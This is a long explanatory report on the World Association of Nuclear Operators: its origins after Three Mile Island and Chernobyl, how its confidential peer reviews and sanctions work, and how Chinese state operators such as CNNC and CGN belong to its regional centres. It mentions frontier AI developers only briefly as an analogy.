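# Chinese nuclear operators in the World Association of Nuclear Operators, and what its peer reviews suggest for AI developers

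## What WANO is and why nuclear operators created it

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is a non-profit association of the companies that run commercial nuclear power plants. Its members tell one another about faults and accidents and send teams of their own staff to examine one another's plants. WANO says it was founded at a meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989 and has more than 125 members, which operate over 460 reactors. They include American, Russian, Indian and Pakistani companies, as well as China's state-owned groups, the two largest of which are China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) and China General Nuclear Power Group (CGN).

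Companies from rival countries therefore review each other's plants, in an industry that every government treats as strategic. Frontier AI developers, which train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have a similar problem because the leading ones are in the United States and China, and a disaster at one could damage them all. Has the exchange between nuclear operators continued despite disputes between their governments? Which of its features could AI developers in rival countries copy? WANO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential, so the evidence on both questions is incomplete, and much of it comes from the industry.

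### How a reactor fails, and whose job it is to prevent it

A power reactor splits uranium atoms and uses the heat to make steam. The fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive products in it continue to decay. If cooling water stops reaching the fuel, the fuel can melt, and radioactive material escapes if the barriers around it also fail.

Three Mile Island, a plant in Pennsylvania, went part of the way down that path on 28 March 1979. Its second unit was running at about full power when it shut down automatically after a pump problem, according to *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association. A valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, and the operators, misreading their instruments, cut back the emergency water. Part of the core melted, though little radioactivity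 got out. *Three Mile Island*, by the Emirati nuclear company ENEC, attributes the accident to a combination of equipment malfunctions, design problems and worker errors. Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, failed differently in April 1986, when the reactor's power surged out of control during a test and explosions tore it open. That accident also resulted from both a flawed design and the decisions of the people running the reactor.

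The operator, the company that holds the licence and employs the control-room staff, has primary responsibility for preventing such accidents. A national regulator sets the rules, licenses and inspects the plant, and can order a shutdown. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental body in the United Nations system, publishes safety standards and sends reviewers to governments that ask for them, but it cannot close a plant. Even the Convention on Nuclear Safety, a treaty in force since 1996, relies on states reporting to one another. *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*, an overview by the World Nuclear Association, a trade body, describes the treaty as an incentive without a system of controls and sanctions. Operators added a further layer themselves by creating industry bodies such as WANO.

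### Three Mile Island and the American model

The first of these bodies was the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979. William Lee, its board chairman, explained the reasons to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in March 1980, in a session recorded in the commission's *Progress, Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). He said the industry "had equated safety with compliance with regulation", and the Three Mile Island accident had shown that to be wrong. A utility could satisfy the rules and still train its operators badly or fail to learn from a fault that had already occurred at another plant.

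Accounts differ slightly on who proposed the institute. INPO's *our history* presents it as a response to the Kemeny Commission, the presidential inquiry into the accident. Lee dated the decision to April and May 1979, months before the commission reported, and an account published by the National Academies also traces the recommendation to an industry committee. The companies seem to have acted first, though the presidential inquiry already under way gave them good reason to hurry.

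Lee also spoke of the utilities' "interdependence". They had come to see that an accident at any one would threaten the future of nuclear power for all, so a well-run company had a selfish reason to care about a badly run one. INPO began with a budget of $11 million for 1980. By March of that year it had 36 staff, 11 of them on loan from utilities. Its first president, the retired vice-admiral Eugene Wilkinson, planned six evaluation teams and wanted each to include a practitioner on loan, if possible for a year or two. The practitioner would bring recent operating experience to the team and go home having seen what many other plants did well and badly.

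Utilities had a financial reason to cooperate with INPO as well as goodwill. Lee expected INPO to certify which utilities were eligible for a new industry insurance scheme to cover the cost of replacement power after an accident. INPO now grades each plant, and the World Nuclear Association reports that the grade directly affects insurance premiums.

*A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that INPO membership is still voluntary and that every American utility with a nuclear plant has joined. Ho Nieh, who chairs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, told Camacho that INPO's process is "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". Newcomers are less convinced. Only one of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had entered INPO's programme for reactor suppliers. Most of the new developers have never built a reactor, and a former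 commission official told Camacho that firms which have not seen the benefits tend to regard INPO as more red tape. This suggests that companies entering a dangerous industry do not automatically see their fates as linked.

### Chernobyl and the Moscow meeting

Chernobyl led the nuclear industry to apply the utilities' argument internationally. In World Nuclear News' *WANO's Ingemar Engkvist on how nuclear industry helps each other*, Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, recalled that Soviet plants had operated with essentially no international oversight. He did not say that this isolation caused the accident. The industry concluded that it could not let any station work alone, because operators everywhere were "hostages of each other".

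Little more than a year after the accident, executives from 29 countries met in Paris to plan an international body. Zack Pate, who had led INPO and later chaired WANO, recalled that virtually all of them agreed it was needed, according to the transcript of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002). The signing took place in Moscow in May 1989. The organisers said nearly all of the 150 authorities then running nuclear plants, in 31 countries, had come, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*. Lord Marshall, the head of Britain's main electricity generator and WANO's first chairman, told them it was "sad that we have needed accidents to persuade us". American and Soviet operators joined the same body six months before the Berlin Wall opened, and exchange visits between Soviet and Western plants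 were among its first projects.

Hansard (1989) records a British energy minister, Michael Spicer, telling Parliament that his department had sent nobody to WANO's launch and that WANO was "independent of Government". The distinction meant little on the Soviet side, where a ministry ran the plants and the minister of atomic power, Nikolai Lukonin, hosted the meeting jointly with Marshall. Marshall's own company belonged to the British state, and Électricité de France to the French one. Independence therefore meant that members dealt with each other as operators, about operating matters, and left diplomacy to others. It did not require private ownership. A state-owned Chinese company fits that description about as well as several of the founders did.

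WANO began with modest aims. The Christian Science Monitor's *Nuclear Experts Unite to Prevent Future Accidents* (1989) lists faster exchange of information, a shared database and direct contact between the staff of different plants. The list did not include peer reviews, in which a visiting team from other operators examines a plant. WANO ran two pilot reviews in each region in 1992 and 1993, the first of them at Paks in Hungary. Pate said the hosts spoke well of the experience, and the other members slowly accepted a programme closely modelled on INPO's. WANO then aimed to review half the world's plants by 2000 and reached 62 percent. By the end of 2009, twenty years after WANO's charter, every commercial plant had received at least one review, according to the World Nuclear Association.

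Members receive most of their services through regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo, with a coordinating office in London. Pate thought this structure invaluable for overcoming differences of language and culture. It also kept the American arrangement intact, since the Atlanta centre shares a building with INPO. But WANO has never had as much power over its members as INPO has. INPO works under one regulator and one legal system, and if a member neglects a finding, INPO can take it to the chief executives of the whole American industry. Because WANO is spread over more than thirty countries, it has to rely more on persuasion, and the World Nuclear Association therefore judges its sanctions weaker than INPO's.

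### Reviews, missions and inspections

There are several kinds of outside nuclear safety review, and press reports often confuse them. The IAEA offers two of the reviews in the table. An Operational Safety Review Team (OSART) mission examines a plant, and the Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) examines a country's regulator.

| Examination | Who initiates it | Who does it | Yardstick | Who gets the result |
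|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's inspection | The regulator, under national law | Government inspectors | Regulations and licence conditions | The regulator, which can enforce it |
| WANO peer review | The operator, as a member | Staff of other operators | Best practice in the industry | The plant and WANO, in confidence |
| OSART mission | A government | IAEA staff and outside experts | IAEA safety standards | The plant, its regulator and its government |
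| IRRS mission | A government | A team led by the IAEA | IAEA safety standards | The government and its regulator |

A WANO peer review and an IAEA OSART mission are similar in size and length. Engkvist describes WANO teams of 15 or 20 people who stay two or three weeks. IAEA's *Operational Safety Review Team (OSART)* describes a three-week visit by two leaders from the agency and up to 16 outside reviewers. The main difference is who reads the findings. One stated purpose of an OSART mission is to give the host country's regulator an independent assessment, and many hosts later post the report on their websites, according to IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?* WANO deliberately keeps its findings from the regulator and the public. Engkvist argues that plant staff will talk openly about their own weaknesses only if what they say does not reach the newspapers or prompt the regulator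 to act against them. He insists that a peer review is not an inspection, since the team is not concerned with whether the plant complies with national rules.

That argument is plausible, but it is also convenient for the operators, because outsiders cannot check whether the candour is real. The IAEA's missions are therefore an important public source on Chinese plants. The agency counted 13 missions in China between 1989 and 2019, and 213 worldwide by May 2022.

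An IRRS mission, which the IAEA has offered since 2006, reviews a country's nuclear regulator. Pate saw the need for this in 2002, when he told the American commissioners that regulators in some countries, which he would not name, lacked independence or authority. Where the regulator is weak, a candid review by foreign operators may be the toughest examination a plant gets, though WANO cannot compel the plant to act on it as a strong regulator could.

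### China's operators and their regulator

China had 64 operating reactors at the start of November 2026, with a capacity of about 68.6 gigawatts, and another 56 under construction or approved, according to Global Times' *Phase III of Haiyang Nuclear Power Complex starts construction* (2026). Tianwan 7, on the east coast, began feeding the grid in October and entered commercial operation on 1 December. The total for the end of 2026 is therefore 64 or 65, depending on whether the November figure included Tianwan 7. A year earlier, the country had 59 commercial units, which supplied 4.82 percent of its electricity in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's nuclear power sector moves toward smarter, greener development* (2026).

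China has the second-largest nuclear fleet by capacity, after the United States. It overtook France in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *New Chinese reactors reach start-up milestones*, and its current five-year plan aims for 110 gigawatts by 2030. Growing at that pace means regularly adding new reactors with new crews, and WANO expects to review each one before start-up.

CNNC controls 28 of the operating units, or just over 40%, according to World Nuclear News' *Seventh unit at Tianwan site commissioned* (2026). CGN is the other large operator. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in China* lists State Power Investment Corporation as the third and adds China Huaneng Group, which runs a demonstration gas-cooled reactor at Shidaowan. Some plants have several owners. CNNC holds half of the company that owns Tianwan, while a second state power group and a provincial investor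 hold the rest, and a Hong Kong utility owns a quarter of CGN's Daya Bay. China bought reactors or designs from France, Canada, Russia and the United States before developing its own, so its operators have practical reasons to learn from plants abroad that run the same designs.

The National Nuclear Safety Administration (NNSA), founded in 1984, regulates all of them. It inspects plants and licenses them in stages, covering site approval, construction, fuel loading and operation. The NNSA sits inside the Ministry of Ecology and Environment, and its head ranks as a vice-minister. In January 2011 the State Council Research Office, which advises China's cabinet, recommended making the NNSA an independent body directly under the cabinet. It also warned that the NNSA's staff of 1,000 would have to more than quadruple by 2020, and that safety culture takes longer to build than technical skill.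 The NNSA remains under the ministry, which by October 2026 had added a department to supervise the safety of nuclear construction, according to Global Times. The Chinese state owns the main operators and employs their inspectors, while visiting teams from WANO or the IAEA include people who answer to neither the operators nor the NNSA.

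## How a WANO peer review is carried out

A WANO team compares a nuclear plant with the best practice its members know of, so a plant that breaks no rules can still get a long list of weaknesses. The findings are secret, but insiders have published accounts of the procedure. Alexey Kovynev, a former shift supervisor at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, joined his first review in 2013 and described the process a year later in Nuclear Engineering International. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025), a guideline that an industry working group wrote for the managers who will host the reviewers, covers new reactors. Both accounts describe how a review ought to go, and some reviews surely go less well.

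### The yardstick and the team

Reviewers judge a plant against WANO's Performance Objectives and Criteria, a document that sets out what a well-run plant achieves and the practices that show it. The document covers 15 areas, according to the chapter INPO wrote for the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026. Some areas match a department, such as maintenance or chemistry, while others cut across departments, such as how well the plant learns from its own mistakes. Kovynev compared the document to a description of an ideal nuclear station. WANO intends it for every reactor technology and culture (*Performance Objectives Factsheet*, 2023). WANO (2019) reported a revision meant to make it easier to use.

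WANO does not evaluate a plant's design or recommend changes to it, according to a summary of its reforms in Nuclear Plant Journal (2018), though teams now check whether a plant looks after the design features on which its safety depends. For example, a team could report that a plant neglects its flood doors, but it would not tell the owner to build a higher sea wall.

Once the host has confirmed the dates, WANO assembles a team of up to 25 people and a leader. The leader must have at least ten years in the industry and have reached the rank of plant manager or similar. Reviewers need five years in the industry and a post such as department head or shift manager. Whenever possible, each of the four regional centres supplies at least one reviewer, so that people trained in several national traditions review the same plant.

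The plant has its own member on the review team, called the "host peer". At a new reactor, this is a senior employee who attends the team's meetings as a full member, disputes conclusions that seem wrong, and helps with the repairs after the team leaves. The plant also names a counterpart for each review area, normally the area's most senior manager, who answers the reviewer's questions and checks the reviewer's facts.

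### Before the visit

The chief executive of a company with a new reactor writes to the regional centre 18 to 24 months before the review. About 18 months before the review, the plant sets up a preparation team. Groups of two or three employees then assess each area against WANO's objectives, and managers question them on the results. The visiting team receives these self-assessments in an advance information package, with organisation charts, procedures and performance data. Kovynev says reviewers of an operating plant get the package about six months ahead. For a new reactor, they must get it at least one month ahead, and everything in it has to be in English.

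The team leader then visits for two to four days to settle the scope and explain the method to the counterparts. Meanwhile the reviewers read the package, mark where the plant seems to fall short, and call their counterparts about those areas, so they arrive with specific suspicions to test.

Staff who have prepared for 18 months will show their plant at its best, and they choose most of the documents in the package. However, reviewers can ask for more documents, and they spend much of their time on site watching people work. It is harder for staff to put on an act for two weeks than to tidy up a set of procedures. Preparing for the review can also lead staff to correct real faults, even if they do so to make a good impression.

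### On site

A review of an operating plant takes at least ten working days. The reviewers first tour the plant in small groups, looking for anything that needs closer examination. They then divide their time between watching work being done, interviewing employees and checking documents. They work in pairs but often split up to cover more. Many depend on interpreters, and Kovynev calls the language barrier a serious obstacle. Some reviewers also watch the plant's own crews handle a staged emergency in the simulator, a working copy of the control room.

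Every day the reviewers meet to compare notes, and they also show their written observations to their counterparts. A counterpart can dispute an observation, and if the two cannot settle it, the plant manager takes the dispute to the team leader. WANO's guideline advises counterparts not to over-react, since reviewers may read that as defensiveness. It also advises them not to fix a fault on the spot unless it endangers people or the plant, presumably because a hasty repair would hide the extent and cause of the problem, which the team needs to see.

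At a new reactor, the team spends the first week reviewing the individual areas. Over the middle weekend it decides which problems to investigate further, and in the second week it looks for their causes, which includes checking whether the plant's leaders can find and fix problems themselves. If the team still lacks an accurate picture, it can stay longer or come back.

The reviewers' notes identify staff by grade rather than by name. The guideline calls it inappropriate for managers to discipline anyone on the basis of these notes. If a company punished a mechanic whom a reviewer had watched, its other mechanics would soon stop talking to reviewers.

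### From an observation to a corrective action

The main product of a review is a list of areas for improvement. Each describes a gap between the plant's performance and excellence that harms or could harm safety or reliability. To write one, the team needs facts that show how widespread the problem is, what it could lead to and what probably causes it, so a single lapse is rarely enough.

WANO does not publish findings from individual plants, but the guideline briefly mentions one possible finding, that a station has no programme for managing reactivity (controlling whatever speeds up or slows down the chain reaction). The details below are invented to show how a team might reach that finding.

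Suppose a reviewer in the simulator sees an operator withdraw control rods, which limit the reaction by absorbing neutrons, while the shift manager is busy with an alarm and nobody checks the move. The reviewer writes down what happened, and the counterpart confirms it. On its own, this could be one person's isolated mistake. But a second reviewer has searched the procedures and found none that requires a check, and a third has learned from the training staff that crews never practise one. When the reviewers compare notes that evening, the lapse looks like an organisational fault. The team drafts an area for improvement and goes over the wording with the counterpart.

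At a new reactor the team would probably class this finding as "safety significant". The label means that the gap is a discernible threat to nuclear safety unless the plant closes it before it loads fuel or starts the first chain reaction. The plant then has to answer in writing. The guideline recommends a four-part method for doing so, which would give something like this:

| Part of the answer | What the plant sets down | In the invented example |
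|---|---|---|
| Gap | How performance departs from what it should be | Crews move control rods without an independent check |
| Driver | Why the gap exists | No manager is responsible for the subject, and no procedure or training covers it |
| Action | What will remove the cause | Put a manager in charge, write the procedure, and train every crew before fuel loading |
| Result | The measure that will show the gap has closed | In simulator tests, every crew checks every rod movement |

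Each action gets an owner and a due date and goes into the system the plant uses to track all its repairs. The guideline warns against actions that lead only to more investigations, data collection or paperwork. A memo reminding crews to be careful would also be inadequate, because it does not address the underlying cause of the problem.

Before leaving, the team discusses its conclusions with the station's managers to make sure they accept the facts. At an exit meeting, the chief executive then hears the main findings in person and is expected to commit to acting on them. At the exit meetings of its own shorter visits, INPO often adds subjective comments, which it calls frequently intuitive, about problems that have not yet affected performance. The review report also lists strengths that other plants might copy. Staff at the regional centre who were not on the team check the findings for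 quality and look for weaknesses that several plants share.

A smaller team, often including some of the same people, returns about two years later to see whether the corrective actions have worked. This follow-up visit is meant to catch problems that remain even though the plant has completed every action on its list.

### The four-year cycle and the quarterly figures

WANO used to aim to review every reactor at least once every six years and encouraged each station to host some outside review every three, according to the IAEA's *Operators*. After a tsunami disabled the cooling at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant in March 2011 and three reactors melted down, WANO moved to a review every four years, with the follow-up after two years. NS Energy reported at the time that the Moscow, Paris and Tokyo centres would need more staff to keep to the new timetable. WANO can count another organisation's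 review towards the four-year obligation if it matches WANO's own in quality and rigour.

Engkvist, then WANO's chief executive, told World Nuclear News that a visit every two years was not frequent enough to show whether a plant's action plans were working. WANO therefore now collects about 60 indicators from every member reactor each quarter (World Nuclear News, *WANO rolls out new enhanced monitoring initiative*). They cover seven areas, including operations, engineering, maintenance and equipment reliability. WANO chose the indicators by searching more than 1,000 past review reports, with help from machine learning, for measurable signs that can precede serious trouble. Naoki Chigusa, Engkvist's successor, gave a growing maintenance backlog as an example.

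WANO's staff discuss each plant's figures at a review meeting and place the plant in a category that determines how much attention it gets, according to WANO's *Overview of services*. They then take the results to the plant's executives. If a plant has long struggled with the same problem, WANO asks all its members whether they have solved it or tried something that failed. INPO runs a similar system in the United States, in which each person monitors about six plants and the worst performers go into a category called Special Focus.

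Quarterly figures should reveal a decline much sooner than a visit every other year. They are also easier to manipulate, since a plant can shrink its backlog by reclassifying jobs instead of doing them, so WANO still needs people on site. Chigusa did not say how often the indicators have warned correctly.

### New reactors and head offices

A pre-startup review takes place one to four months before a reactor receives its first fuel, normally after the plant has run its systems hot to test them. The team concentrates on whether the site is moving from construction to operation, and spends little time on equipment outside the safety systems. Many programmes are not yet running at that stage, so the reviewers often have to judge plans. The guideline lists typical safety-significant findings in areas including control-room crew performance, shift manager effectiveness, fire protection, and keeping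 stray objects out of the machinery. WANO opened an office in Hong Kong in 2012 for these reviews because it expected most of the world's reactor start-ups to be in that region.

Peter Prozesky, WANO's chief executive before Engkvist, said in EPRI Journal's *Advancing Safety in a Growing, Interconnected Fleet* (2017) that if a pre-startup review finds shortcomings, "WANO will require remediation" before fuel loading or start-up. This is an obligation of membership, but the legal permission to load fuel comes from the national regulator, and an operator that had it could go ahead against WANO's advice. The timing still helps the reviewers, because an owner who is eager to start has a strong reason to close the gaps quickly. It also puts the reviewers under pressure, because a serious finding can hold up a project that has cost billions. If start-up then stalls for more than a year, WANO may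 repeat the review. It carries out a full peer review two years after the reactor connects to the grid.

Corporate peer reviews examine the head office, where some plant problems begin. Reviewers of a single plant may find too few experienced mechanics, for example, when the cause is a hiring freeze that headquarters imposed on every site. WANO requires a corporate review every six years, covering governance, oversight of the plants, human resources and communications. By 2018 every member had hosted at least one. The American version also covers how the company manages risk and whether it pays for major plant modifications, and INPO checks progress about halfway through the six years.

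### Learning from other plants' accidents

The reviews now help to enforce WANO's original programme, the exchange of reports about events at members' plants. Members must report any event that meets set criteria. WANO's analysts look for patterns in the reports and issue several kinds of document, including short briefings that workers read just before a specific job and Significant Operating Experience Reports (SOERs). The SOERs explain what contributed to major events and recommend precautions. When an event makes the news, chief executives also get a brief early notice of what happened and why.

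The SOERs are the closest thing WANO has to rules. Members must carry out the recommendations, and review teams check whether they have, including at new reactors before fuel is first loaded. Visiting engineers can therefore check whether a plant in one country has applied a lesson from another.

The system depends on honest reporting, and Prozesky admitted that WANO still occasionally found units that reported no events in an entire year, which he called "silent" units. It is much more likely that staff failed to report events than that nothing went wrong all year, so WANO looks into the reporting culture at such plants. It has no comparable way to notice a plant that reports its small faults but does not report an embarrassing one.

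Governments can also restrict information sharing. INPO's policy is to give WANO all its event reports and guidelines, but INPO says in the NRC's 2026 report that increasingly complex American export controls have limited this in recent years.

### Who sees the findings

WANO gives a review report to the company that owns the plant and to the regional centres, and it does not discuss reviews with anyone else. Its members' website also holds results from past reviews, but outsiders cannot open them. In World Nuclear News' *WANO sees harmonisation as a key goal for nuclear operators*, Prozesky explained that every member has signed a confidentiality agreement with WANO, and that a third party with a legitimate reason to see something must sign one too. A host may share the results of a pre-startup review with its regulator, within the limits of its WANO membership.

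Prozesky's main argument was that reviewers can be "far more aggressive and forthright" with a weak plant if they know their words will stay private. Kovynev, like Engkvist, adds that plant staff would be less open if their conversations became public. The agreements cover good findings as well as bad ones. This makes sense, because if plants could publish flattering reports, people could infer that those that published nothing had done badly.

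After Fukushima, WANO's governors debated at length whether to publish its peer reviews, as the IAEA does for many of its OSART missions. They decided that WANO could disclose its purpose and methods but not its findings.

The remaining objection is that outsiders cannot check the reviews. In *The Practice of Peer Review in the International Nuclear Safety Regime* (1997), the legal scholar Monica Washington examined both safety missions and the treaty meetings at which states review one another, and wrote that peer review could be effective when accompanied by peer pressure and public scrutiny. WANO has given up the public scrutiny. The Oil Spill Commission's *Changing Business as Usual* (2011) records similar criticism in the United States, where the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has accused INPO of examining some plants with too little rigour and asked whether it can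 be impartial when the industry funds it. INPO acknowledges the arrangement, writing in the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* that the industry had "placed itself in the role of overseeing INPO activities".

Experience with the IAEA counts against the strongest claims for secrecy. Its missions use similar methods, sometimes with the same reviewers, and governments keep inviting them although many of the reports become public. Prozesky would answer that published reports are more polite, which may well be true, but no outsider can compare them with the confidential ones. The case for secrecy is convincing for interviews and observation notes, whose release could seriously harm an employee. It is weaker for a plant's overall grade, which exposes no employee. Keeping the grade from the public mostly protects the company, although reviewers might hesitate to give a low grade if they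 knew it would be in the next day's newspapers.

In the United States, reviews can be confidential and still give the regulator some access. NRC staff may observe INPO's evaluations if the plant agrees. When INPO finds a breach of federal rules, it tells the company, which is supposed to report it. If the company does not, INPO has committed to making sure the NRC learns of it. This commitment covers only legal violations, so the many weaknesses that break no rule stay between INPO and the company.

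### What makes a member act

A visiting team cannot give orders, so WANO relies on chief executives not wanting to look bad in front of one another. Since Fukushima it has also given each plant an overall rating from 1 to 5, so that the chief executive can see how the plant's safety compares with the rest of the industry worldwide. In September 2017 Prozesky told EPRI Journal that he wanted chief executives to discuss these ratings with each other. A month later, after WANO's general meeting in South Korea, he told World Nuclear News that they had shared the industry's performance "in a very transparent way". He did not say whether they were shown each company's ratings, and the pressure on them depends a good deal on that.

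In the American version, run by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the utilities' chief executives learn each other's grades. The Oil Spill Commission, which the president set up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster, studied INPO as a possible model for the oil industry and described how this works. At INPO's annual conference, its president takes the chief executives, 26 of them at the time, into a private room and reveals the grade of every site. About 40 percent of sites had a 1, the best grade, 40 to 50 percent had a 2, and 10 to 15 percent had a 3 or a 4. The chief executive of a site with a 4 has to explain it on the spot. No site had received a 5 since the late 1980s, and according to the commission that grade triggers a shutdown. At the dinner afterwards, INPO congratulates only the companies with a 1. The commission quotes one chief executive who said the method gets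 "the whole top level of the utility industry focused on the poor performer".

Besides avoiding embarrassment, sites with top grades pay lower insurance premiums to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual company that covers property damage, decontamination and lost power. In 2011 NEIL's staff could look at the grades in INPO's office but could not take copies. INPO now gives NEIL the evaluation reports themselves, on its members' instructions, and NEIL reads them for anything that could affect whether a company is insurable. A company that left INPO would have to show NEIL how it would obtain equivalent oversight, and the commission reported in 2011 that none had ever tried.

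If a member does not respond, INPO's chief executive speaks to the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, to the member's board. As a last step, INPO can suspend the company. The best-known use of this pressure began in December 1984, when INPO's inspectors reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where employees were sleeping during their shifts. INPO sent more inspectors and sharper letters. The regulator eventually ordered the plant to shut down, an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for restarting it, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

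The industry remembers Peach Bottom as proof of INPO's power. The case also shows how long private pressure can take, because more than three years passed between the first reports and the dismissals. People living near the plant had no access to what INPO knew. The NRC, not INPO, closed the plant. The commission concluded that self-policing can supplement government regulation but cannot replace it.

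WANO has much less leverage over its members. Its *Who are our members* describes membership as voluntary, and Prozesky and Nuclear Plant Journal presented the WANO rating as guidance for chief executives, without linking it to insurance premiums. WANO can monitor a reluctant member more closely, offer more help, send people back to the plant, and raise the matter with the company's leadership. If these steps fail, cutting the member off would be a poor remedy, because the plant would lose access to event reports and visiting reviewers and would operate in isolation, as the Soviet stations did before Chernobyl.

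## How CNNC and CGN take part in WANO

China's nuclear groups are ordinary members of WANO. They vote at its general meetings, sit on its Governing Board and must host reviewers, as other members do. Their plants, however, are divided among all four regional centres, so of two Chinese plants with the same American reactor design, one gets its services from Tokyo and the other from Atlanta. WANO also has an office in Shanghai that may become a fifth centre. WANO describes the office as international and independent, while Chinese official accounts present it as a gain in national influence.

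### When they joined

China had no working power reactor when operators signed WANO's charter in Moscow in 1989. Its first, at Qinshan near Shanghai, started up in 1991. WANO's public member lists don't give joining dates, but Chinese plants had joined by January 2006. A WANO map from that month, available from the US government laboratory PNNL, shows Daya Bay, Qinshan and Tianwan among the members' plants, although Tianwan had not yet entered commercial operation.

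According to World Nuclear News' *WANO to open branch office in China* (2019), WANO had four Chinese groups as members by 2019: CNNC, CGN, State Power Investment Corporation (SPIC) and China Huaneng. The companies that run individual plants also join in their own right, and WANO's Governing Board decides on their applications. WANO (2024) records that the board admitted CNNC's Zhangzhou company in March 2021 and CGN's Huizhou and Cangnan companies in April. All three were still building their first reactors, which left them time to prepare for the pre-startup review.

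### Which centre each plant belongs to

Every member must join at least one regional centre and may join several. Members pay the London office for basic membership and the regional centre for services. WANO's member list for July 2022 lists Chinese companies in all four centres. In 2026, WANO's *Tokyo Centre*, *Paris Centre* and *Atlanta Centre* still listed the same Chinese plant companies.

| Regional centre | Chinese group | Plants | Origin of the reactors |
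|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | CGN | Daya Bay, Yangjiang, Ningde, Hongyanhe, Fangchenggang, Taishan, Lufeng, Huizhou, Cangnan | French at Daya Bay and Taishan, mainly Chinese designs elsewhere, many of them with French roots |
| Tokyo | CNNC | Qinshan (three companies), Fuqing, Hainan, Sanmen, Zhangzhou | American at Sanmen, Canadian at Third Qinshan, mainly Chinese designs elsewhere |
| Moscow | CNNC, through Jiangsu Nuclear Power Corporation | Tianwan | Mostly Russian |
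| Atlanta | SPIC | Haiyang and a demonstration plant | American at Haiyang, a Chinese design derived from it at the other |
| Atlanta | China Huaneng | Shidao Bay | Chinese gas-cooled design |

Reactor origin explains part of this pattern. A reviewer who has run the same type of reactor knows where it tends to go wrong, and a fault report is easier to act on when it comes from a plant with the same equipment. The supplier's country has often trained the first operators, so the two sides already know each other. Daya Bay's French reactors therefore suggest a link to WANO's Paris centre, where the French operator EDF is a member. Tianwan's reactors suggest a link to the Moscow centre, since six of its eight units, counting those still under construction, are Russian. *China's nuclear sector moves from catching up to global leadership* (闫, 2026), an article on the official website China.org.cn,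 says that Tianwan relied on Russian experts to commission its first two reactors and commissioned the next two on its own.

Haiyang uses the AP1000, a reactor from the American company Westinghouse, and belongs to WANO's Atlanta centre. Southern Nuclear, which runs the American AP1000s at Vogtle in Georgia, also belongs to Atlanta. Sanmen has AP1000s too, but it belongs to the Tokyo centre, probably because it is a CNNC plant, while Haiyang belongs to SPIC. Third Qinshan is similar. Its reactors are Canadian, and Canada's operators belong to Atlanta, but it belongs to Tokyo with the rest of CNNC. The South Korean operator, which also has experience of Canadian reactors, is a Tokyo member too.

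Most plants therefore seem to join the same centre as their parent group, with Tianwan as the main exception. Groups may have chosen their centre based on where their early reactors came from, which would fit CGN's membership in Paris and SPIC's in Atlanta. This does not explain why China Huaneng, which has a Chinese gas-cooled reactor, belongs to the Atlanta centre.

If geography alone decided membership, every Chinese plant would belong to WANO's Tokyo centre. Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* describes affiliation as "mainly geographical", but the closed Chernobyl plant moved from the Moscow centre to the Paris one, so members evidently have some choice. Tianwan may once have belonged to two centres, since the 2006 map marks it with two symbols, presumably for Moscow and Tokyo. Several European operators of Russian-designed reactors, including the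 Czech and Finnish ones, appear under Moscow in the 2022 list and under Paris in the 2026 one. Tianwan's operator stayed with Moscow, and its chairman still represents that centre on WANO's board.

Belonging to four centres gives the Chinese groups a wide range of foreign contacts. In 2022 the Tokyo centre's members included the main Japanese, South Korean, Indian and Pakistani operators, as well as Taiwan Power Company. Two Chinese state companies, SPIC and China Huaneng, receive their WANO services through the Atlanta centre. They are two of its 11 voting members, alongside INPO, the American industry body. The centre's director, Steve Meng, is also an INPO vice president.

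### Who votes

WANO divides its members into five categories, and only Category 1 members vote at general meetings. They are operators, plant owners or organisations that plants have authorised to represent them. Category 2 members run plants but let another member represent them. Category 3 is for part-owners that do not represent the operating company, and for non-regulatory organisations with a safety mission. The regional centres make up Category 4, and Category 5 is for newcomers that have not yet poured the first concrete for a reactor. In its report for 2021, WANO counted 127 members, with 48 in Category 1 and 62 in Category 2.

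The Chinese groups generally vote on behalf of their plants. CGN is in Category 1, and the nine companies that run or are building its plants are in Category 2. SPIC and China Huaneng have the same arrangement in Atlanta. CNNC almost certainly has it in Tokyo, because all seven of its plant companies there are in Category 2. There are therefore four Chinese voting members, or five if Tianwan's operator votes separately in Moscow.

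The United States has the world's largest fleet but only one voting member, because INPO represents every American operator. Japan's operators also act through a single body. WANO does not state in its online membership rules whether votes are weighted by fleet size, so this comparison may exaggerate Chinese voting power. Even with equal votes, four or five Chinese members out of 48 could not win a vote at a general meeting without wide foreign support.

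The China Nuclear Energy Association, an industry association that describes itself as a bridge between its members, the government and foreign counterparts, signed an agreement with WANO in 2019 and became a Category 3 member, which gives it no vote. According to Nuclear Engineering International, its main affiliation is with the London office until Shanghai becomes a full regional centre. It also has secondary links to all four existing centres. Since no single regional centre covers the whole Chinese industry, the association is well placed to pass on lessons between groups that belong to different centres. Its links with the government make it less clearly separate from the state than WANO's own offices.

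### Chinese office-holders and staff

The Governing Board sets WANO's policy. According to WANO's *Governance and structure*, each regional centre supplies three governors: the chair of its regional board, the chief executive of its largest member and one person the regional board nominates. WANO's chairman, president and chief executive also sit on the Governing Board.

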